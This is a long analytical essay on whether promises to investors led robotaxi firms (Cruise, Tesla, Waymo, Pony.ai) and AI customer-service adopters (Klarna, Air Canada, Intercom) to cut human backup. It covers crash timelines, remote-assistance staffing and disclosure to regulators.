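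The share of time and the distance between sessions are also consistent. At an average of 10 miles per hour, a car covers the four to five miles between sessions in 24 to 30 minutes. If it receives help for 2 to 4 percent of that time, each session lasts between half a minute and just over a minute. An assistant with 15 to 20 cars would then be busy for 30 to 80 percent of a shift.

The spokesperson said the cars often sent requests for help before they were certain to need it, for example when construction blocked their path, so a session every few miles does not mean the cars were failing that often. But these figures leave out every case in which a car needed help and did not request it.

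Vogt's remark about cost is plausible. At the $30 hourly wage and 16-hour day used earlier, remote assistants for 400 cars would cost $3.5 million to $4.7 million a year. Cruise's expenses were $700 million in the third quarter of 2023, according to MarketBeat's *General Motors Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). At that rate, the assistants' wages would be less than 0.2 percent of its annual expenses.

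### The crash, second by second

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise dealt with regulators after the crash. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) released the firm's report with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

On the evening of 2 October, a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side when their traffic light turned green. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

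| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---:|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | It detects a fault and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

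Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by starting to brake at least 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

A human driver would probably not have dragged her. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision like this one. The car was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this, so the car drove on at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

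After the impact, the Cruise car's software never identified the woman underneath. The car stopped because one wheel was spinning against her leg, and the software treated the mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault. Luu points out in notes on the report that the car could otherwise have kept going for up to 100 feet.

The car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic. San Francisco officials had repeatedly complained about disabled Cruise cars blocking the road, so the company had good reason to make its cars clear the lane. But with a person under the car, staying still was safest.

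### What could the remote staff have done?

More remote assistants would hardly have helped. The car sent its control room in Arizona a three-second video of the moments after the impact. If the assistants could watch the clip only once it was complete, at least three seconds had passed before they saw it. Exponent estimates that drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so even with no network delay, an assistant would have reacted after five or six seconds, about when the car began to stop by itself. Chief operating officer Gil West told colleagues the next morning that the car had moved one to two lengths before remote assistance connected.

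It is unclear what the assistants saw. According to a colleague's interview notes, one said you could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two people only after Cruise's mass layoffs. One declined an interview, and the other did not reply.

A safety driver would have had a better chance of preventing the dragging. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. But safety drivers are not always alert. Cruise's remote staff also watched the cars that still had drivers and told supervisors when a driver seemed drowsy or let go of the wheel.

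Fortune (2023) reported that Cruise responded by recalling all 950 of its cars to update their software so that they would stay stopped after a similar crash. The update is a more direct remedy than hiring assistants because it works before anyone has to look at a screen.

### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. He had worked this out from data at the remote assistance centre. More than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed government officials later that day.

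Cruise's staff planned to show officials a 45-second video and wait for questions. Notes from the meeting to prepare for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, described the car's second movement as the "Biggest issue candidly". But Wood's home internet connection kept interrupting the video, and nobody from Cruise told NHTSA or the California DMV about the dragging. When the video played properly for the city's transport, police and fire officials that afternoon, they immediately asked about the second movement.

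NHTSA received the full video the same day, but the DMV had to wait ten days. Cruise had also made a paralegal mainly responsible for its written crash reports to NHTSA. The first two reports left out the dragging, although NHTSA required details of what happened after a crash. The third, a month later, included it.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October for two reasons. The car's behaviour raised doubts about whether the rest of the fleet could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. Cruise had also failed to disclose the pull-over manoeuvre at its first meeting with the DMV, which learned of it from another agency.

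Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within a day, which supports this conclusion. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, and interviewed no regulators. It also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

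Cruise's statements to the press are much harder to defend. Hours after senior members of its communications team knew otherwise, staff were still telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact. Senior leaders had discussed correcting the company's public statement and decided not to.

Cruise had enough people to answer its cars' requests, but it made poor use of what those people knew. Nobody seems to have interviewed the remote assistants about the crash until more than a week later. Safety staff also lacked the authority to stop the service. On 3 October, the safety and engineering teams asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a fix, and Vogt and West said no. They closed the crisis response that evening.

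On the morning of the suspension, Barra gave GM's investors a much more positive account, telling them that Cruise had driven more than five million driverless miles with far fewer collisions than human drivers. Cruise had learned the previous afternoon that the DMV might suspend its permit, but Barra did not mention this in her prepared remarks and may not have known. The Justice Department and the SEC later opened investigations into Cruise, as the company confirmed in January 2024, according to IoT World Today.

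### Did the growth targets change the design?

Cruise started a driverless ride service in San Francisco in September 2021, a month before GM presented its targets to investors, and expanded rapidly in 2023. On the first of the four tests, the targets could therefore have influenced the pace of expansion, but not the original decision to run cars without safety drivers.

Expansion improved the numbers Vogt showed investors, such as cars, cities and rides. The second test also depends on whether hidden numbers got worse. One former employee told Mathews that Cruise's cars "were not ready" and that its internal count of "unwanted public interactions", such as cars freezing in the middle of a junction, was too high. Another said Cruise had tested the cars thoroughly before the 2022 launch, and that small problems had then led it to shrink or stop the fleet. Without the counts, we cannot tell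 whether they worsened as the fleet grew.

The third test rules out cost cutting as the reason for the expansion, because the expansion helped raise Cruise's quarterly expenses by $200 million in a year. Competition is a better rival explanation, since a former employee recalled a constant feeling that GM was watching and that Waymo was ahead. Cruise kept its remote assistants, whose wages were too small to matter, although a company eager to tell investors that it needed no humans would have had reason to cut them anyway.

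The evidence on the fourth test, which looks at documents and witnesses, is about how fast Cruise expanded. One person told Mathews that Cruise had an internal goal of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023, and that Vogt was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night". These are anonymous recollections, and Vogt declined to comment. Quinn Emanuel had access to internal messages, but its assignment did not cover the safety of the cars. The messages it quotes about outside pressure concern hostile news coverage rather than investors. No public document links the pull-over rule or the number of assistants to a promise made by GM.

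The growth targets therefore probably encouraged Cruise to expand faster, but there is no good evidence that they led it to reduce its remote backup. The faster expansion may still have contributed to the crash, which was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. A smaller fleet would have taken longer to drive that far, giving engineers more time to find the flaw.

### GM stops paying for robotaxis

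Vogt resigned in November 2023, and GM laid off about 900 Cruise employees and cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion. A new chief safety officer could veto any step of the relaunch. Cruise also stopped including shares in its employees' pay, which gave them less reason to care about the company's valuation.

In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. Automotive Fleet's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Service, Opts to Advance Super Cruise* (2024) reported that Barra cited the considerable time and expense of expanding such a business and GM's other priorities for its capital. Jacobson said that GM had already invested $10 billion and had talked to potential outside investors, but that none of the options served its shareholders. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

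Saving money on remote assistants must have played almost no part in that decision. GM combined Cruise's technical staff with its own engineers to work first on Super Cruise, a driver assistance system for privately owned cars. The customer in the driver's seat is the human backup in those cars, and GM does not have to pay them.

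## How do Tesla, Waymo and the Chinese robotaxi firms back up their cars now?

With Cruise gone, the main robotaxi companies tell investors different things about the people who back up their cars. Tesla promises cars with nobody on board and gives dates for them. Waymo says its cars always do the driving, and has set no public date for operating without remote staff. Pony.ai promises to have each remote assistant cover more cars.

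Tesla shows the clearest sign that a promise to investors affected human backup. It removed its first safety monitors around the date it had given investors, which saved it very little money. But it has missed most of its other dates, so promises alone cannot explain when it takes people out of the cars.

### Tesla's dates and Tesla's cars

In April 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. An employee called a safety monitor sat in the passenger seat of each car and could intervene.

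| Date | What Tesla told investors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | No robotaxi service until June 2025 |
| January 2025 | Unsupervised paid rides in Austin in June | Rides began in June, with monitors |
| July 2025 | Rides for about half the US population by year-end | Austin with monitors, San Francisco Bay Area with drivers |
| October 2025 | No safety drivers in large parts of Austin by year-end; 8 to 10 metro areas | First cars without monitors around year-end; Dallas and Houston in April 2026 |
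| January 2026 | Seven more metro areas by the end of June | Two by then, three more in July |
| April 2026 | A dozen states by year-end; customers' own cars probably in the fourth quarter | Two states by October; customers' cars delayed |
| July 2026 | Rapid growth in miles for the rest of the year | 380,000 miles without monitors so far |
| October 2026 | Customers' own cars in the second quarter of 2027 | Nearly 2 million miles without monitors so far |

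Musk had very little evidence for his July 2025 forecast. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026) quotes his prediction that half the population would have the service within about five months. When he made it, the Austin cars had covered about 7,000 miles, according to *Earnings call transcript* (2025), which is roughly what an average American driver covers in six months.

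Tesla came closer to the January 2026 target described in The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. It launched unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April (Tesla, 2026). Miami, Orlando and Tampa followed in July, while Tesla was still preparing to launch in Phoenix and Las Vegas, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). The update lists the robotaxi service as "live" in seven metro areas, including the Bay Area, where every car has a safety driver.

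By July 2026, Musk was talking less about dates and more about risk. On that month's earnings call, he told investors that if a robotaxi injured even one person, it would make headlines worldwide and regulators would immediately clamp down (Tesla, 2026, webcast). A Wells Fargo analyst asked why the fleet was still in the dozens. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, replied that growth was exponential but still at an early stage. Reuters' *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) called the executives' tone "more guarded" than a year earlier, when Musk had promised "hyper-exponential" expansion.

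The October delay concerned customer-owned cars, which Musk had said in April would probably start driving unsupervised in the fourth quarter. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Elluswamy moved this to the second quarter of 2027 and narrowed the plan. Owners will be able to add their cars to the fleet that Tesla manages, so the cars will drive themselves only where the robotaxi service already runs. Those zones cover small parts of six metro areas, and the cars mostly keep to slow roads.

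With a managed fleet, Tesla can limit how many cars its remote staff look after, and where. A customer's car that drove itself anywhere would need remote help wherever it went, and Tesla has so far supported a few dozen cars in a few districts.

### The meaning of "unsupervised"

Tesla's mileage figures are easy to misread because accounts of its calls have used the same words for different things. By October 2025, the Austin fleet had covered about 250,000 miles. Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) calls these "unsupervised" miles, and TeslaMagz's *Tesla Q3, 2025 earnings call* (2025) says the fleet ran "without drivers". The driver's seat was empty, but a human monitor rode in the front passenger seat. Parameter's *tesla tsla stock tax credit deadline drives record sales but earnings disappoint* reported at the time that safety drivers remained in all the vehicles.

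The 380,000 miles that Elluswamy cited in July 2026 exclude rides with a monitor, according to Reuters. Nearly all of those miles came after the October call, so an investor who subtracted the figure given on that call would get only 130,000 unsupervised miles for the nine months in between, which is far too low.

Paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in total by then, so a Tesla employee was on board for about 85 percent of the distance. That share has since fallen quickly. Tesla's cars had covered nearly 2 million miles without a monitor by the end of September, so the total without a monitor grew by about 18 percent a week after the July call. Reuters puts Waymo's total at more than 220 million miles by the end of March.

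### Did the monitors leave when the data allowed it?

Tesla met its June 2025 launch date by putting a human monitor in each car, which was a sensible way to keep a promise to investors without giving up human backup. It is harder to judge what happened at the end of 2025, when the first cars ran without monitors, as Musk had said in October they would.

The Austin mileage could not have shown that this was safe. When an event has not happened in n miles, one can be about 95 percent confident that its true rate is below three per n miles. If the Austin cars had covered 250,000 miles without a serious crash, and the monitors had never needed to prevent one, the true rate could still have been as high as one per 83,000 miles. On American roads, there is very roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles driven. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the cars crash no more often than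 that would take 1.5 million miles without such a crash.

Tesla had other evidence, however, from customers who had driven 6 billion miles with Full Self-Driving while supervising it themselves. Elluswamy explained in Tesla's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), from April, how the company uses supervised driving to decide whether to expand. It runs a large fleet of test cars across the United States, and when a driver intervenes, engineers simulate what the car would have done otherwise.

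This method could justify removing monitors after far fewer miles in Austin, because it draws on rare events from the whole country. But it depends on the simulation being accurate. If the simulated pedestrian steps back and the real one would not have, the engineers will count a necessary intervention as unnecessary. Outsiders cannot judge how often this happens. On the April call, a Wells Fargo analyst asked which safety metrics Tesla tracks, such as miles per intervention, and what their current values were. Elluswamy said Tesla tracks all the metrics the analyst mentioned, but gave no figures.

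In July, he told investors that the cars had driven 380,000 miles without monitors and with "zero notable incidents", and that any reports involved other road users hitting stationary Teslas. Tesla did not define "notable". By the same arithmetic, 380,000 miles without an incident only rules out a rate above one per 127,000 miles. Two million miles with no serious crash would be much better evidence about ordinary crashes, but almost no evidence about deaths, which happen about once per 80 million miles on American roads.

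Tesla's pace after the first removals suggests that its promised dates did not decide everything. Musk had promised no safety drivers in "large parts" of Austin by the end of 2025. In August 2026, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* only that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors. The promised date may have determined when Tesla removed monitors from the first few cars, and caution may have determined how quickly it removed the rest. This is a guess from the timing, but a company that cared only about dates would have moved faster.

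Musk also said in April that most of the problems holding the service back were inconvenient rather than dangerous. Cars stopped at railway crossings or ambiguous signals, and some circled a block repeatedly because construction had closed a road on their route. In one case, a line of Tesla robotaxis could not turn left and waited behind a bus that a Waymo had hit. Either a monitor or a remote worker can help in such situations, so removing the monitor moves the work to the remote staff.

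Tesla gives its remote staff more control than most competitors do. It told Senator Markey's office that they can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. At that speed, a car travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay, compared with four metres at 30 miles per hour. The limit makes sense for moving a stuck car out of a junction, but driving remotely at that speed would be little use on a fast road.

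A remote driver also needs a connection. Musk said in April that a Tesla does not need a mobile signal to drive safely. In July, he said robotaxis need coverage everywhere, and that Tesla would install Starlink satellite terminals in its purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, partly to keep cars from getting stuck where there is no signal. Both statements can be true, because a car may drive safely without a signal but still need one so that somebody can free it when it stops.

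The Cybercab has carried passengers in Austin since 3 September, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). Federal regulators have sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the car meets safety standards. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so Tesla cannot go back to using a conventional safety driver if the software performs poorly.

Tesla has not published how many remote workers it has on duty, how many cars each one covers, how often they take control, or what standard a car had to meet before its monitor left.

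### Tesla and the four tests

Tesla's removal of its monitors passes the first test. In October 2025, Musk gave investors a date for removing them, and the first cars without monitors ran about two months later. Engineers may already have planned the change, in which case Musk was reporting a decision and did not cause it.

The change also improved a number that Tesla shows investors. Elluswamy said the company tracks unsupervised miles, which exclude miles driven with a monitor. Data on whether interventions, blocked junctions or remote takeovers increased at the same time would help with the second test, but Tesla has kept those numbers private.

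The third test gives the strongest result, which is that wages cannot explain why Tesla removed monitors from such a small fleet. At the wage and hours assumed earlier, a monitor in each of 50 cars would cost about $8.8 million a year. Tesla was worth about $1.48 trillion before its July results, so a 0.1 percent rise in its value would equal more than 160 years of that cost.

Labor costs can explain why Tesla wants to remove the monitors eventually. A million robotaxis with a monitor in each would cost $175 billion a year at the same wage. Tesla therefore has an ordinary business reason to learn early how to run cars without monitors, and learning with a few dozen cars costs less than learning with a few thousand.

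Musk's pay strengthens the case for an investor motive. Two weeks after the October 2025 call, shareholders approved his new share award by 1.89 billion votes to 565 million, according to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025). R&D World reports that each of the award's 12 parts requires both a higher market value, from $2 trillion up to $8.5 trillion, and an operating goal. One of these goals is a million robotaxis in commercial operation.

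Another goal is 20 million vehicles delivered, and Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* shows that unsupervised robotaxis count towards it. Removing monitors from a few dozen cars makes no difference to either goal. The market value targets are a more plausible incentive to remove them, because investors already value the company based on robotaxis and robots. Tesla's shares traded at more than 166 times expected earnings in July, according to Reuters.

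Tesla's shares fell 9.8 percent after the July call, wiping more than $140 billion off its value. Tesla also reported that day that operating income had fallen by 57 percent in a year and that free cash flow had turned negative. As with Block's jump, this makes it hard to tell how much of the move was a reaction to the company's caution about robotaxis. Executives who watched the fall may still have concluded that expanding slowly hurts the share price.

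Tesla does not pass the fourth test because no internal document or witness links the removal of the monitors to investors. Executives publicly attribute the timing to safety analysis.

In California, Tesla has the same investors and similar software as elsewhere, but it keeps a driver in every car. Lambert attributes this to the company's unwillingness to give the California DMV the data required for more automated operation. If he is right, a disclosure rule has kept drivers in Tesla's Bay Area cars while the investor narrative favoured removing them.

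### What seven firms told Senator Markey

Tesla's silence about its remote staff is typical of the industry. On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars. Markey's office published the results on 31 March and asked NHTSA to investigate (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

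Companies have a respectable argument for refusing to publish how often their cars request help. A car that requests help early, as a precaution, may well be safer than one that does so only when it is stuck, but it has a worse intervention rate. If regulators or investors ranked companies by the raw rate, engineers would have a reason to make cars request help less often. But companies could avoid much of this problem by explaining what they count, as Cruise did in 2023 when it said that many of its cars' requests were precautionary.

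The companies were more open about delay. The table gives the one-way delays, in milliseconds, that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported. A dash means the office reported no figure.

| Company | Average delay | Worst case |
|---|---:|---:|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, American staff | 150 | – |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional, car to worker | 300 | – |
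| Motional, worker to car | 80 | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

The differences in average delay matter less than they seem to, because a remote assistant needs seconds to understand a scene anyway. Motional has the slowest link, but it usually also has a person in the vehicle. Tesla's missing figure is the most important one, because its staff can drive the cars remotely and delay directly affects how well they can steer and brake.

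All the companies told the office that remote staff cannot make their cars do something dangerous, but the school bus case casts doubt on this. Zoox wrote that even if a worker's picture of the scene is out of date, the robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo said its system can reject suggestions.

Several companies also said that their cars stop safely if they lose contact with remote staff. Markey's office takes this as proof that the cars depend on those staff. That seems too strong, because a car could stop as a precaution even if it were able to drive on without them. The better objection is that the connection can work while nobody is free to answer, as happened in San Francisco's blackout.

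### How Waymo's cars get help

Each Waymo remote assistance session starts with a request from a car, and staff do not watch every car all the time. Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, gives the example of a construction zone where traffic cones have been knocked out of line. The car cannot identify the open lane with confidence, so it slows down, pulls to the side if it can, and sends its camera and sensor data to an assistant. The assistant replies that the right lane is closed and the left one is open. The car compares this with its own sensor data, then proceeds, requests more information or stays where it is.

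This design needs far fewer people than constant monitoring, so about 70 assistants can serve 3,000 cars. But assistants can help only with problems the car has recognised. If the software misjudges a situation with high confidence, the car doesn't send a request.

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, emphasised the car's role over that of the humans who assist it. Waymo said its vehicle "is always in charge of the dynamic driving task" (SAE International's term for the work of driving) and called human guidance "just one additional input".

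Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety expert, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that this wording avoids the question. He points out that an accelerator pedal has also been just one input to a car's computer for decades, yet the person pressing it is still a driver. Being in charge of a task is different from doing all of it. If an assistant tells a car what colour a traffic light is, Koopman says, the assistant is doing part of the driving, and he notes that this happened in one reported Waymo mishap. He also rejects Waymo's statement that the car is responsible for its own driving, because a car is not a legal person and cannot be responsible for anything.

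SAE International's standard gives Waymo some support, because the standard counts telling a car that an object is an empty bag as remote assistance, which is very similar to identifying a traffic light. Koopman suggests that a Waymo may drop to Level 2 for tens of seconds while it gets help. Level 2 is a poor fit, because a Level 2 driver supervises the car throughout, while Waymo's assistant answers one question and moves on to the next car.

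Koopman's argument about the consequences of remote help is stronger. A wrong answer from a remote assistant can send a car through a red light, whatever the assistant's job title. He therefore wants regulators to judge the safety of the car and its remote staff together, and to decide who needs a licence and who is accountable. He suspects that companies put this off because they expect to stop needing remote staff within months, and says they were already wrong about this a year earlier.

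Miller is much more sympathetic to Waymo. He compares its assistants to air traffic controllers and notes that taxi drivers have always radioed their dispatchers for help. In his view, a car that can detect situations it can't interpret is better designed than one that guesses. He adds that Waymo had not hidden its remote staff, since it described the system in a detailed blog post in May 2024. But he criticises the whole industry for preferring to keep such staff in the background.

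### The workers in the Philippines

Waymo had been less open about where its assistants work. When Markey asked at the hearing, Peña said that some are in the Philippines. Markey called this "completely unacceptable", citing safety and national security. His office later found that about half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas and that none of the other six companies uses overseas assistants.

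Waymo argues that network infrastructure affects delay more than distance does. By its own figures, signals to its overseas staff take two-thirds longer, but the difference is a tenth of a second, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 1.3 metres. Accountability is a stronger concern. Miller, who defends remote assistance in general, thinks help from another country makes oversight harder. An American regulator cannot easily inspect a control room in Manila or question the person who gave a bad answer.

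Moving work abroad also reduces the cost of human backup without reducing the number of people. Suppose half of Waymo's 70 assistants on duty are overseas and cost $5 an hour instead of $30. The company would save about $7.7 million a year, or roughly $2,600 per car. Keeping every assistant in the United States and doubling the number of cars each one covers would save more, about $9.2 million, but would leave half as many people on duty. Cost cutting is enough to explain the move abroad, though the company may have had other reasons, such as covering American nights with people working in the daytime.

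### What Waymo's investors are told, and the freeway pause

Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, reports Waymo's results together with those of several unrelated businesses in a segment called Other Bets, so its public shareholders cannot see what Waymo spends on operations or remote assistance. Waymo also raises money privately, including $16 billion in February 2026 at a $126 billion valuation. Outside investors in such a deal can ask for intervention rates and staffing plans before they commit, and if they received them, they know more about Waymo's human backup than the Senate does.

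Waymo did not advertise its number of assistants, and disclosed the figure of 70 only after Markey asked. Waymo therefore fits poorly with the idea that a company cuts its human backup to impress investors with its ratio of assistants to cars.

Fortune reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars continued to drive on city streets.

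Miller gives a confusing construction zone as a typical case for remote assistance, but neither Waymo nor the state has disclosed whether these cars sent requests. More assistants would have made no difference if the cars sent none. If they did send requests, the assistants may have had too little information or time. The pause reduced the risk by narrowing the conditions in which the cars operate, but Waymo lost rides as competitors were expanding.

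The four tests give little support to the investor explanation in Waymo's case. Waymo has made no dated public promise to eliminate its assistants, so the first test cannot compare such a promise with its staffing. The second test requires a company to have presented the ratio to investors as a measure of progress, and Waymo did not. Wages alone can explain the move overseas, and no document or witness ties the size of the workforce to investors. The investor narrative may have had more influence on the words Waymo uses. A company valued as the owner of a self-driving system has a reason to insist that the car is always driving, and to not disclose who helps it until a senator asks.

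### Ratios as a route to profit in China

Pony.ai gives investors a remote assistance target they can track, one assistant per 30 vehicles. This is a more modest claim than Tesla's because Pony.ai acknowledges that people are still involved, and analysts can ask next quarter whether the company reached the target.

The ratio of cars to assistants does not measure how much the cars have improved. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and one assistant for every 20, then grows to 3,000 cars and one for every 30. Under the square-root staffing rule used earlier, with one-minute answers, the company could handle about 2.3 requests per car per hour at the smaller size and about 1.6 at the larger. The cars would each need to send about 27 percent fewer requests for an assistant to cover 50 percent more of them. Some of the gain comes from pooling, and the company might get the rest from better software,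 cars that request help less readily, or longer waits.

The way a company helps its cars also limits how many cars each worker can cover. Miller reports that WeRide and Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese search company Baidu, use remote driving. A worker who is driving one car cannot help another until the manoeuvre ends. If 3,000 cars each need one session an hour, lengthening each session from one minute to five raises the average number of busy workers from 50 to 250. The company then needs about 280 people on duty, or one for every 11 cars, compared with one for every 46 when workers only answer questions.

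Investors who compare robotaxi companies by their ratio of cars to remote workers may therefore be comparing workers who do different jobs. A company that relies on remote driving can greatly improve its ratio by having those workers advise the cars instead, even if the cars get stuck as often as before. That switch could be progress, since the car then does the driving, but it could also leave a stopped car waiting for a ground crew because no remote worker is allowed to move it.

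Pony.ai passes the first test in a limited sense, because it announced the target before the deadline. It also passes the first half of the second test, since assigning more cars to each assistant directly improves the published number. It has not published the intervention rate, which would show whether the assistants' workload rose.

The third test depends on how many cars each assistant covered at the start. If assistants cost $5 an hour and cover 16 hours a day, going from 20 cars per assistant to 30 saves about $490 a year per car, or $1.5 million for a fleet of 3,000. Going from three cars per assistant to 30 saves about $8,800 per car, or $26 million. The larger saving could easily justify the change even if the share price didn't move. The smaller one looks more useful as a sign of progress than as a source of profit.

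For the fourth test, Pony.ai's executives have openly told investors that they were reducing the cost of remote assistance to make the business more profitable. The promise to investors and the cost cutting are the same plan, so there is no clear answer to which of them set the ratio. It is more useful to ask whether the company, having told analysts that the number would keep improving, would leave the ratio at 30 if its cars began to need more help.

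## What happened when firms told investors that AI would replace customer service staff?

Klarna, the Swedish payments company, told the public that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive said cost cutting had gone too far and promised that customers could speak to a person whenever they wanted. But Klarna's accounts show that a year later it was spending slightly less on customer service per transaction than before the promise.

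Harm in customer service is usually less visible than a car crash. Customers may act on wrong advice, lose money because nobody resolves a fraud report or a mistaken debt, or be unable to reach a person at all. A lender that fails to register a return, for example, may charge a late fee on goods the customer has already sent back. Fintech Takes (2025), a newsletter that examined Klarna's prospectus, found that consumer service fees, mainly late fees, rose from 12 to 16 percent of transaction and service revenue between 2022 and 2024. The rise may have nothing to do with customer service, but a lender that charges such fees can earn money from a case it should have resolved.

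### Who answers for a chatbot's error?

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. It also linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for a refund of the difference, but Air Canada refused.

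In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

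The decision does not bind other courts, but it makes it hard for a company to blame its software. It may still barely change companies' incentives, because few people sue over C$650. If a chatbot costs 100 customers that much each, and two of them win the same award as Moffatt, the company pays about C$1,600 and the other 98 customers lose nearly C$64,000 in total.

### Containment and resolution rates

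Companies that sell or use automated agents often report a containment rate, the share of conversations that never reach a person. A resolution rate is supposed to measure the share that solved the customer's problem. The software can easily record whether it transferred a conversation, but it often cannot detect whether the customer left satisfied or gave up.

The table shows 100 invented conversations, before and after a company makes the option to ask for a person harder to find.

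| Outcome | Person easy to reach | Person hard to reach |
|---|---:|---:|
| The automated agent solves the problem | 60 | 60 |
| The customer accepts a wrong answer | 10 | 10 |
| The customer gives up | 10 | 20 |
| A person takes over | 20 | 10 |
| Containment rate | 80% | 90% |

The containment rate rises by ten points even though the agent solves no more problems than before. If the company counts every customer who leaves without complaining as a success, its resolution rate also rises by ten points.

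Pricing can reward this. Intercom launched its customer service agent, Fin, at 99 cents per resolution. It counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Under that rule, Intercom could bill for up to 80 conversations in the first column and 90 in the second, a gain of $9.90. If each conversation with a person costs Intercom's client $5, the client saves $50 on staff and is also better off, leaving only the ten customers who gave up worse off.

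Both companies therefore have a reason to write strict escalation rules, such as offering a person only after four failed answers instead of two. Salesforce originally charged $2 per conversation for its own agent, Agentforce, whether or not the agent solved the problem. That pricing removes the seller's reward for avoiding a transfer to a person, but the buyer still saves on staff.

Payment per resolution gives the seller a reason to improve its agent, because the seller earns nothing when the agent hands a case over to a person. A contract could keep this incentive and reduce abuse by paying only if the customer does not return with the same problem within, say, a week. The seller would still be paid for customers who had given up for good.

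### Klarna's 700 agents

In February 2024, a month after the global launch of its OpenAI-powered assistant, Klarna announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats (press release in FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Klarna said customers were as satisfied as with human agents, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent, and customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected the assistant to improve its 2024 profit by $40 million.

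The figure of 700 agents is plausible. It implies that each agent handles about 3,300 conversations a month, or 20 an hour over 160 working hours, which an agent could manage with short questions and several chats open at once. Repeat inquiries are also a better measure than containment, because they catch some of the customers who left without a solution.

Shares in Teleperformance, which runs call centres for other firms, fell sharply as soon as Klarna made its announcement, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). The venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that every company it talked to wanted to know how to get "the Klarna customer support thing" (Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*). Klarna's story may therefore have influenced staffing at companies that knew little about how well its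 AI assistant worked.

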